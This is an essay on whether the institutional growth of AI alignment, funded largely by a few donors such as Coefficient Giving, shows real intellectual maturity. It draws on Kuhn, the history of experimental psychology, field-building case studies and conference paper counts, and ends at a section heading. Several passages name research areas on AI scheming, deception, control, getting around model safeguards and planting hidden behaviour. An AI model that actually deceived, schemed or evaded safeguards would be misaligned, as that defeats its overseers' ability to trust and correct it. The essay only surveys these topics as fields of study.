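# Whether institutional growth shows intellectual maturity in fields built by philanthropy

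## How a few donors built AI alignment, and what maturity would mean

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also covers governance and security. Both grew up mostly outside universities and public science agencies. A handful of rich donors paid for the research, and also for the fellowships, courses, institutes and publishing forums that older sciences already have. A *patron* is a foundation or rich donor who pays for a large share of a field, and *field-building* is spending meant to enlarge and organize a field rather than answer one research question.

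By late 2026, alignment has the outward look of an established discipline. Beginners can apply to four fellowships, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* treats their project lists as the field's bets on how to train its next researchers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026.

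Yet alignment researchers have for years called their own field "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field without a *paradigm*, meaning a concrete achievement that the research community accepts as the model for further work.

Signs of this are easy to find. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a running post on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety lab, replied that mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally) was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people doing it could have done something else. Interpretability is one of the largest branches of technical safety work. This is only one forum exchange, but the patron's own call for founders, Coefficient Giving's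 *Project Tailwind*, also advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". It is unusual for a field with this much money to have such problems without anyone responsible for them.

### Two things that can come apart

*Institutional growth* means that a field gains people, money, organizations, training programmes, societies and venues. *Intellectual maturity* means that people in the field agree on what its problems are and what counts as solving them, and that the field has results that later work builds on and outsiders can check. A *marker* is an observable feature, such as a journal or a replicated result, that someone takes as evidence of maturity.

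Growth is fairly easy to measure, but maturity is harder, partly because its definition has four parts and a field can meet some of them without the rest.

Researchers in a mature field can disagree about answers, but they have to be asking roughly the same questions. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a split that runs through alignment's whole history. The founding institutes thought that aligning a very capable AI was an extremely difficult technical problem and that AI progress would eventually accelerate sharply. The researchers and donors who gained influence after 2015 thought the problem was more tractable and expected gradual progress. The split still shows in what people want to do next. Some hope to use language models to automate safety research, while others want to halt advanced development until a technical solution is in sight.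 These groups may be working on different problems, even though they use the same terms.

A mature field also needs agreed standards for what counts as a result. Campos and Schiff contrast AI alignment with the environmental movement, which can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions. Funders can't run repeated trials of human extinction to see which grants helped, so they rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicator depends on the strategic views already in dispute. Campos and Schiff's best example is a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Critics think the grant sped up AI and so raised the danger. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Years later, the two sides still have no shared way to settle the dispute.

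Another sign of maturity is accumulation, meaning that later work builds on earlier results. Alignment has at least one clear case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. RLHF came partly out of safety research and became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. A keyword count of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By contrast, agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, was once close to the core of the field but faded after 2021 with its central problems unsolved.

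The last part of maturity is that outsiders can check the results. Campos and Schiff note that donors set up forums for safety research without formal peer review, so much of the early checking fell to people inside the same small community. This doesn't make the work wrong, and an outsider can rerun an experiment from a blog post if the code is there. An argument about how some future system will behave is harder for an outsider to check, wherever it appears.

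### Where the money came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field's oldest organization in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI, originally to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff came to think that such a system could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and in 2005 the institute turned to preventing that. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, by most accounts. A small group of private donors kept MIRI going, with the investor Peter Thiel as the lead donor. Only a few people were working on the problem, and there were hardly any grants.

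That changed in 2015. In January the newly founded Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which produced an open letter, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, began an AI risk programme under Holden Karnofsky. It soon became the main grantmaker, and by 2023 it had given $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff. Early grants went to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ($5.6 million in 2016) and to a policy centre at Georgetown University ($55 million over five years, from 2019). The steepest early rise in Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety, from about $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, came mostly from a single grant to OpenAI.

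The order in which donors acted matters more than the amounts they gave. At first, the field had no specialized curricula, university programmes, credentials or record of success. Campos and Schiff point out that donors therefore had to choose people and teams without the usual signals of credibility. The donors then paid for much of what would later produce those signals, including online courses and training programmes like MATS. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the result as a pipeline of talent into AI labs, academia, think tanks and the federal government.

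Critics describe the same history less favourably. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, traces hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI, or a moratorium on it, largely to a small circle of donors and more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy disputed the charge. Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about who paid for the field, that doesn't settle whether the field's claims are true.

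The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 showed the risk of depending on a few donors. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes the following year. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It also reorganized itself into funds that other donors could join. Its own commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

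More money may follow, and much of it would come from the companies whose products the field studies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a projection by the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The older donors may also be less separate from the industry than they look. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn both have a lot at stake in AI.

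### Counting the people and the money

The usual staff figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that updates its author's earlier count. It estimates that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 and 500). The author listed every organization found in a search, done partly with an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety.

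These counts cover AI *safety*, which is much broader than alignment. Technical staff doubled over the three years, while staff in governance, policy and advocacy grew fivefold and account for 400 of the 700 added posts. Even the technical list includes AI security firms and training programmes, and about a third of the people on it are classed as "miscellaneous".

The individual entries are rough. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18 and added that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. One version of the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. These discrepancies don't put the direction of growth in doubt, but they make the second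 digit of the figures unreliable.

The evidence on staff is patchier for 2026. A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring found that in many cases the only available sources were outdated or unreliable. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Papers are easier to track. A keyword search that counts each safety paper once finds 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, so papers have multiplied far faster than staff. Some of that growth probably comes from researchers elsewhere in machine learning adopting the field's terms.

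A database from 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, papers, laws and the founding of organizations. Its itemized grants total about $764 million. Philanthropies gave about $415 million of that, governments $339 million and an industry-backed fund the remaining $9 million. The largest category is field-building, at $326 million, though that includes some large government programmes. Interpretability received about $1 million, presumably because AI companies do much of that work in-house.

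The database includes only what its compiler collected. The compiler took recent years from live primary sources and early years largely from retrospectives, so part of the apparent surge after 2023 comes from more thorough collecting. The $764 million total is based on only 79 entries, some of them whole government budgets spread over four or five years. Coefficient Giving alone made 226 grants in 2025, according to a separate digest of AI safety funders. The total is a large underestimate, since the database has $177 million from Coefficient Giving across all years, about half of what Coefficient Giving reports committing in 2025.

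This undercuts one of the compiler's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That finding may hold within the database, but the foundation's commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, well above the $339 million the database lists for all governments in all years. The government entries are surely incomplete as well, so the true balance is uncertain. Even so, the field still has one dominant patron. According to the funders' digest, Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70% of roughly $550 million in philanthropic giving in 2025, and a little over half of the roughly $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Much of the rest of the 2026 money would come from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

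### Three views of what the growth shows

On one view, journals, societies and training programmes appear once researchers share a way of working, as Kuhn thought, so their presence is evidence of agreement. On another, institutions help create agreement, because money brings people together early and they develop common problems and methods over years of working side by side. On a third, a field can go on hiring, publishing and training newcomers, and look mature even to its own members, without ever reaching agreement.

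The two views differ partly over timing. Alignment had fellowships before it had a settled method, which seems to count against the claim that institutions follow agreement, unless its defenders say they never meant institutions funded by a patron. This order of events fits the view that institutions create agreement, but those who hold it need to say how long a field can go without agreement before that counts against them, and whether the more than ten years since the Puerto Rico conference is long enough.

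There is also a dispute about how much a marker of maturity shows when a donor has paid for it. If a donor can start a journal or a fellowship in any field, mature or not, then its existence is weak evidence that the field's ideas are good. If the donor also chose most of the people in the field, their agreement might reflect that selection. Approval from governments and AI companies seems like better evidence, since they have their own reasons to want work that holds up, but they have been hiring from the same donor-funded pipeline, so it is unclear how independent their judgment is.

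## The view that institutions follow agreement

The view that journals and societies are a sign of agreement comes largely from *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn, who trained as a physicist, had spent a year among social scientists and was struck by how much they argued over what their problems were. In the chapter, he tried to explain how a group of researchers gets past that stage.

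Kuhn's main example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and put repulsion down to mechanical rebounding. Others gave the two equal weight. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, which explained conduction but left various attractions and repulsions hard to explain. The experimenters mostly read each other's work, but none could take any foundations for granted, so they kept arguing about the basics.

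Several people who believed electricity was a fluid had the idea of bottling it, which led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. The best argument for Benjamin Franklin's theory was that it explained how the jar worked. The theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it did better than its rivals. Kuhn thought a paradigm only had to do that and leave plenty of problems for other people to solve.

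Such an achievement attracts most of the next generation. Some older researchers convert, and the profession ignores the rest. The abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", as Franklin put it, apart from one pupil. Researchers who accept the achievement can leave the foundations to textbooks and write short articles for one another. Kuhn thought that a group usually also starts specialist journals, founds a society and claims a place in the curriculum at this point.

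On this view, it is reasonable to infer agreement within a field from its institutions. A short technical article only makes sense to readers who already accept its starting points, so a field still arguing about them would have trouble filling a journal with such articles.

The agreement doesn't have to be complete. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and electricians stayed divided over this for years. They soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid and two-fluid theories, and both sides kept using Franklin's results. So the amount of disagreement among alignment researchers is weak evidence about whether the field is mature. Whether they can build on the same results while they disagree matters more.

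### The limits Kuhn set

In the same passage, Kuhn excluded fields like medicine, technology and law from this claim because they exist mainly to meet "an external social need". Patients need doctors whether or not the doctors share a theory, so the existence of a medical school is poor evidence of a shared theory.

Kuhn also limited the pattern to a period, from roughly the early nineteenth century until shortly before he was writing. By then, he wrote, "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". Once having a journal brings status, people have a reason to start one before they agree on anything. Kuhn wrote this about four decades before anyone founded an alignment institute, so a defender of the view can't apply the passage to alignment without further argument.

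The electricity example shows rival schools disappearing, but it also can't show that specialist institutions followed. By Kuhn's dating, electricians came to share foundations between 1740 and 1780, before the modern pattern of journals and societies existed.

Kuhn's later work offers a version of this view that suits alignment better. *Scientific revolutions, specialization and the discovery of the structure of DNA* (Politi, 2017) quotes his description of new specialties splitting off from an older field or forming where two fields overlap. His examples of overlap were molecular biology and physical chemistry. The parent fields carry on, and the new specialty gradually acquires journals, a society and often university chairs. Molecular biology got its own journal in 1959, six years after the discovery of DNA's structure. Politi argues that the formation of a new specialty is still a revolution,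 but only for the scientists who move into it.

In this version, no school has to defeat its rivals. Kuhn noted in 1962 that biochemistry never had a period of warring schools, because it combined specialties that were already mature. Alignment might similarly be combining machine learning with decision theory, philosophy and computer security. If so, it could adopt machine learning's methods and standards of evidence without waiting for someone to give it a shared paradigm, as Franklin did for the study of electricity.

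### Acceptance at machine-learning conferences

If alignment has inherited those standards, machine-learning referees should be accepting its papers. Their acceptance is the best evidence for the view, since the field's donors don't run the big conferences.

A 2026 count covers all papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model classified each of the 55,794 papers, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety or something else, such as fairness, reliability or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 as safety papers. Their number rose more than a hundredfold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

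The hundredfold figure is so high in large part because the 2019 number was tiny. Starting from 2020 gives a 38-fold increase. The conferences also grew more than fourfold after 2019, so safety's share of accepted papers is a better measure. That share rose about 25-fold.

The compilers admit that the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy, and they published the model's reasoning for each paper so that others could check it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) criticizes AI safety for neglecting harm to Black people. It supports this criticism with a similar count, which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences and has measured error rates. The two counts give nearly the same shares.

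| Year | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) | – |

Silva ran a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They matched 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper or a side note, but much of this could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. A human reader sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 cases where these labels differed, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, this label is the least reliable, and it matters most here because it separates papers about safety from papers that only mention it.

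The close match between the counts is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Both counts used models from the same company, DeepSeek, with only titles and abstracts as input, so they could easily share mistakes. Such mistakes could not explain a trend this large, but they could make the exact percentages wrong.

The people who compiled the three-conference count searched the full texts of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve for a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of the papers had a tie to at least one name on the list. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder appeared in 10. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to the list, compared with 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026, or about 16%.

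Most of the growth therefore came from people with no visible link to the field's patrons, and donors can't have produced it simply by paying the authors. The 16% is a lower bound, though. The search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, and the compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. A researcher who came to the subject through a donor-funded course would also count as an outsider. (A small grant from BlueDot, which runs such courses, paid for the count itself.)

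### What the referees agreed to

A referee can accept a paper on how a network represents a concept without having an opinion on whether the work will help with alignment. Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts mention no harm, and that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the total. All three fit easily into ordinary machine learning, where a paper typically reports a method and a score.

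The problems that most distinguish alignment from the rest of machine learning hardly appear in either count. Out of 2,182 safety papers, Silva found 28 on scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, or control (ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users). The three-conference count has 101 papers on the same four topics, out of 2,328. Both shares are under 5%. The counts cover different years and venues, but the gap between them is wide enough to suggest that the labels for individual topics are unreliable. Much of this work comes out as preprints, company reports and forum posts, which conference referees haven't judged, so its absence from the counts doesn't mean that nobody does it or that the people who do it disagree.

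Alignment's own new journal makes the difference in standards unusually clear. The Alignment Journal began inviting submissions in 2026. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim should still matter if one deletes any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The editors plan to reject several kinds of paper without review:

- benchmarks and datasets
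- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- training techniques without a principled basis, judged mainly by performance
- interpretability results that report what was in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish

Many of the safety papers at ICML or NeurIPS probably fall under one of these headings, so the conference referees and the journal's editors seem to disagree about what counts as a contribution to alignment. This may partly be a division of labour, since a new journal has little reason to publish what other venues already take. The journal's founders say in *An alignment journal coming soon* that the current system underserves foundational work.

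The founders' other reasons sound a lot like Kuhn's remark about prestige. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, they complain that workshops don't provide formal publications for career progression, and they argue that public communication about AI risk works better with peer-reviewed research. These are sensible reasons to start a journal, but they would apply just as well in a field with very little agreement. Donors are also paying for the launch.

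### Whether rival schools have shrunk

On Kuhn's original account, rival schools should be dying out, but AI safety's most obvious rival, AI ethics, is not. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination and has often been at odds with AI safety. Silva found that ethics held steady at 5% to 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety grew past it.

The two camps don't mix much either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That probably overstates the divide, because the study sorted authors by keywords, and just over half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both sides. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "compartmentalized coexistence" in which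 the camps share conferences but talk past each other. It also points out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

None of this counts much against the view if safety and ethics are separate specialties with separate problems, as Kuhn's later account would allow. The schools within alignment are a better test. Agent foundations seems to be in decline, with only 27 papers in the three-conference count. Nollet's school declined because it lost to a theory that better explained the phenomena Nollet studied, but agent foundations shrank while its central problems were still open, so its decline may show only that researchers moved to other questions. The profession has not expelled it. The Alignment Journal lists agent foundations among the topics it especially welcomes, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, is one of the journal's senior editors.

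### Kuhn's exception, and what would decide the matter

Alignment as a whole seems to fall under Kuhn's exception for fields that meet an outside need. Donors fund it because they fear what badly aligned AI could do, and companies fund it because they need products that behave well. If that's right, its fellowships and institutes, like medical schools, are weak evidence of agreement because they exist to meet that need. The exception also weakens the criticism that alignment lacks a single paradigm, since medicine and law do useful work without one.

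Parts of alignment could still become sciences in Kuhn's sense. He thought established sciences had grown out of medicine and the crafts as well as philosophy. The study of how trained networks generalize could separate from alignment in the same way.

Kuhn later described what such a science would need in a reply to his critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Researchers must be able to make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena, and the predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. Astrologers made predictions too, but apart from a few cases like the tides, they couldn't say in advance which ones would come true. The methods of prediction must also rest on a theory that explains why they work as well as they do and suggests how to improve them, and improving them must be hard enough to occupy talented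 people. Kuhn offered no recipe for meeting these conditions, and he said that social scientists who hoped to meet them by first legislating agreement on fundamentals had misread him.

A good test for alignment would be to state in advance how a new model trained with a particular method will behave in situations unlike its training, then have other groups check, including people who expect the method to fail. They would need to agree beforehand on what to measure, which is itself a problem. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 and found no coherent system of measurement to go with them.

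Citations would be easier to check. About 800 of the 2026 conference papers have no known tie to a safety organization or funder. If these papers build on the same few alignment results as research inside the field, then outsiders have accepted something close to a shared model for further work. If they mostly cite other machine-learning papers and mention safety in the introduction, the hundredfold growth is evidence that the topic is popular.

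## The view that money and institutions come first and help create agreement

When critics complain that alignment grew before its researchers agreed on much, field-builders reply that fields have to grow first. Researchers reach agreement through years of full-time work. They try an approach, find out why it fails, and tell other people who are stuck on the same question. A dozen people doing this in the evenings, in different departments, are unlikely to get far. But universities mostly hire people to teach existing subjects, and the referees who advise public agencies need an accepted standard for judging proposals. So someone else has to pay researchers before they agree, and in alignment a few rich donors did.

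Ordinary accounts of how disciplines form partly support this view. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) describes a "long gestation period" before geobiology became a mature field. According to the report, most new disciplines mature when they attract a "critical mass of participants" whose numbers and output justify new societies, journals and departments. In this account people come before institutions, but somebody still has to employ those people while their numbers grow.

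### A career for experimental psychologists

Ben-David and Collins (1966) made the best-known sociological argument for this view in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*. They asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany when people in France and Britain had similar ideas. They argued that the ideas behind a new science are usually available for a long time and in several places, but grow into a field only where someone can make a career of them. Linköping University's current project on 22 research areas, *The origins of new disciplines in biology*, starts from the similar premise that there are always more good ideas than resources.

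Kusch's *Psychologism* (1995) explains that physiology had more prestige than philosophy in nineteenth-century Germany, but philosophy offered better chances of a chair. An ambitious physiologist could therefore do well by moving into philosophy and using laboratory methods there. Ben-David and Collins called this "role hybridisation".

Wilhelm Wundt's career fits the pattern. He trained in medicine and worked in Heidelberg as an assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, the university passed Wundt over for the post, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*. Wundt took a philosophy chair in Zürich in 1874 and another in Leipzig in 1875, and founded a psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879.

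The new field grew quickly. In 1892 experimental psychologists held 3 of Germany's 39 full professorships in philosophy. By 1913 they held 10 of 44, and 7 of those 10 had studied with Wundt or one of his students. The United States had 43 psychology laboratories by 1900, and Wundt's students had founded 12 of them.

Later historians found that philosophy chairs were harder to get than Ben-David and Collins assumed, and that people often specialized in psychology to gain an edge over other philosophers. Kusch accepts this but thinks the idea of a hybrid role still holds. Another, broader explanation is that the German university system, as Greenwood describes it, was hospitable to new disciplines in general, including linguistics.

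Wundt's post already existed, which weakens the comparison with alignment. Leipzig would have had a philosophy professor whether or not experimental psychology succeeded, and Wundt had to compete with other philosophers for the job. A patron who creates a post for an alignment researcher can also influence who gets it.

The figures on chairs and laboratories also measure growth rather than agreement. In 1896, seventeen years after the Leipzig laboratory opened, Wundt was still arguing against the view of Oswald Külpe, a former student and another founder of the field, that psychology could be reduced to physiology. Wundt also came to believe that experiments were of little use for studying thought, will and emotion. The paid role seems to have helped the field grow, but it's much less clear that it helped psychologists agree on what they were studying.

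### What intellectual movements need

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to say what helps such groups succeed in any discipline. They had in mind organized efforts to change a field against resistance from other people in it. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four main propositions, which come to roughly this:

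- A movement is more likely to start when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as funding, jobs, data and prestige.
- It does better if it has places where members can spend a lot of time with potential recruits.
- Its members have to present their ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of people already in the field.

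A patron can pay directly for much of what the second and third propositions require. Alignment fellowships are places to recruit in this sense, because a newcomer spends months working with an established researcher.

Frickel and Gross illustrated the theory with varied successes and failures, but it was only a starting point. In the interview, Frickel said case studies alone can't support general conclusions, and he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries.

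In this theory, a movement succeeds when it gains prestige and some institutional stability, whether or not it is right. Frickel called new ideas "necessary but insufficient" for explaining which side wins, and gave the example of climate change deniers, who organized earlier than climate scientists and blocked policy for years. If the theory is correct, alignment's funding and recruitment help explain why it grew, but they would explain the growth of a mistaken movement equally well.

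### Muehlhauser's case studies

Luke Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time of that interview and later joined Open Philanthropy. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examines what helped eight fields and movements grow: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Its main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. For an academic field, these methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals.

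Bioethics is the strongest case for funding a field early. From the late 1960s, the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations and other funders supported centres where philosophers and theologians could work on medical ethics full time. Muehlhauser estimates that this cost $10 million to $20 million through the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and teachers used a textbook by two bioethicists because doctors hadn't written one.

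Money was only part of the reason, though. American doctors had also largely given up the subject. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who argues that bioethicists had much less influence in Europe, where medical societies kept control of it. And although the textbook gave bioethicists a common vocabulary of principles, such as autonomy and justice, Muehlhauser thinks they probably hold a wider range of views today than the founders did.

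In other cases, some agreement existed before the major donor arrived. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation decided in the 1980s to concentrate on it, and the foundation eventually spent $451 million. Law and economics, the most successful part of the conservative legal movement, took its methods from economics. Henry Manne organized seminars that 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990, and the Olin Foundation paid for centres at leading law schools. The seminars and centres spread an existing way of thinking very effectively, but alignment's patrons are trying to help create one, which is harder.

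Cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) show that patrons can also keep a field alive for decades without much growth. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about whether either would work might fully explain the lack of growth. Another possible reason is that their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged the neighbouring sciences they needed to recruit from.

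Muehlhauser acknowledges examining only bioethics fairly thoroughly and allotting less than ten hours to the conservative legal movement. He also says it was often unclear how much difference philanthropy had made.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Muehlhauser picked them partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in 2016, and partly because good histories were available. Fields that disappeared after five years of foundation support probably have few book-length histories, so the study can't show how often field-building works. Several of the cases are also political movements, which succeed by changing laws or winning over judges. The practical advice may still be good, but the cases are weak evidence that growth leads researchers to agree.

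### Why alignment's funders paid early

Open Philanthropy has said that a good way to learn about an unfamiliar cause is to fund people with concrete ideas early and check on their progress. By this reasoning, a grant can be worthwhile even if the project fails, provided the funder can tell that it failed.

That proviso caused trouble with MIRI. When Open Philanthropy raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, a critic in an online discussion asked what criteria it was using and suggested stating exactly which questions the new field should answer, or what a successful project should achieve in five years. A defender of the grant liked these ideas but thought they would be hard to carry out, because researchers didn't yet agree on what alignment research should look like. The critic replied that people can share standards of evidence without sharing a paradigm, and that a funder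 who drops those standards can't tell a new science from nonsense. This seems right, and the defender partly conceded it by saying that setting out the field's basic questions would itself be a significant success.

Open Philanthropy gave a fuller justification in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million over five months. It argued that most current safety techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, so they may fail for more capable systems. Making those systems safe seems to require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that "preparadigmatic, fundamental research" often takes many years or even decades to produce useful techniques, but argued that there may still be enough time for it to help.

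The foundation's priorities in the call were more cautious than this reasoning suggests. It marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites, and most of these involved experiments on language models, such as getting around their safeguards or planting hidden behaviour in them. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, where methods are about as unsettled as anywhere in the field. So it was mostly asking for work that machine-learning researchers already know how to judge. It also wanted benchmarks that would let researchers compare interpretability methods on the same tasks, which is close to funding agreement directly.

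### How long to wait

If money helps create agreement, agreement should eventually follow growth. Funders who don't say when they expect it can always respond to a lack of agreement by asking for more time.

One argument for patience, made about alignment in another online discussion, is that demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. The founders have exciting ideas, and young researchers join them and fill in the details. It then takes 20 or 30 years for a younger generation to criticize the founders seriously or find common ground between rival founders. The field can settle into what Kuhn called normal science, steady work within a shared paradigm, only after that. The person who made this argument knew of no case where anyone had sped this process up.

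The figure is one person's impression of how academic fields develop, not the result of a count. The wait may sometimes be shorter. Warren Weaver's programme at the Rockefeller Foundation began funding what became molecular biology in 1933, twenty years before the discovery of DNA's structure.

When alignment will mature depends largely on when the field is said to have begun. On the usual schedule, it would mature between 2035 and 2045 if it began in 2005, when Yudkowsky's institute turned to preventing harm from AI, or between 2045 and 2055 if it began in 2015, when large donors arrived. But Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. If they are right, alignment will probably mature too late on either count.

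Field-builders take this as a reason to spend more and sooner. That makes sense if the field mainly lacks people, but less so if the delay comes from newcomers adopting their teachers' assumptions. In that case, more fellowships under the same mentors could even lengthen the delay, and paying people to attack the founders' ideas might work better. Using AI for some of the research could also save time, though people would still have to agree on how to judge its results.

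Patrons can recognize failure and change course. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticized much of the conservative legal movement. His criticisms included that its public-interest law firms were organized by region and too close to local businesses. In response, several foundations moved their money, and the next generation of firms won far more important cases. Alignment's donors have no court records to judge by, so they would have to decide in advance what failure looks like.

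A reasonable deadline might be 2035, twenty years after the large donors arrived. By then, researchers with different training and funders should be building on some of the same results. They should also be able to agree on an experiment that would change minds on one of their old disputes, such as whether today's training methods will still work on much more capable systems. If they can't, the view will have failed for alignment, however large the field has become.

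A shared vocabulary shouldn't count as success. The defender of the MIRI grant warned that if the foundation announced a large grant scheme, existing teams would start using the funder's terms to describe work they were already doing.

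## The view that growth can hide a lack of agreement

Critics of field-building think relabelling of this kind can shape a whole field. A patron announces an interest, and applicants describe their projects in the patron's terms. The patron funds some of them, and they take on students and fellows, who learn from them which terms to use, what to read and which problems to work on. After ten years, most people in the field talk alike and work on similar things. An outsider would naturally take this for consensus, even if no result had ever persuaded anyone.

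A field can appear to reach agreement without anyone being dishonest or changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers divide evenly between two approaches. At each round of funding, a patron renews 80% of the grants for one approach and 40% for the other. After three rounds, about 26 people still work on the favoured approach and 3 on the other. If each group then trains newcomers in proportion to its size until the field is back to 100, about 89 people will work on the favoured approach.

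A patron who backed an approach because it worked would make a field look just as uniform as a patron who imposed one regardless. Uniformity alone is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers came to agree on the merits or the patron imposed the agreement.

### A warning from inside the Rockefeller Foundation

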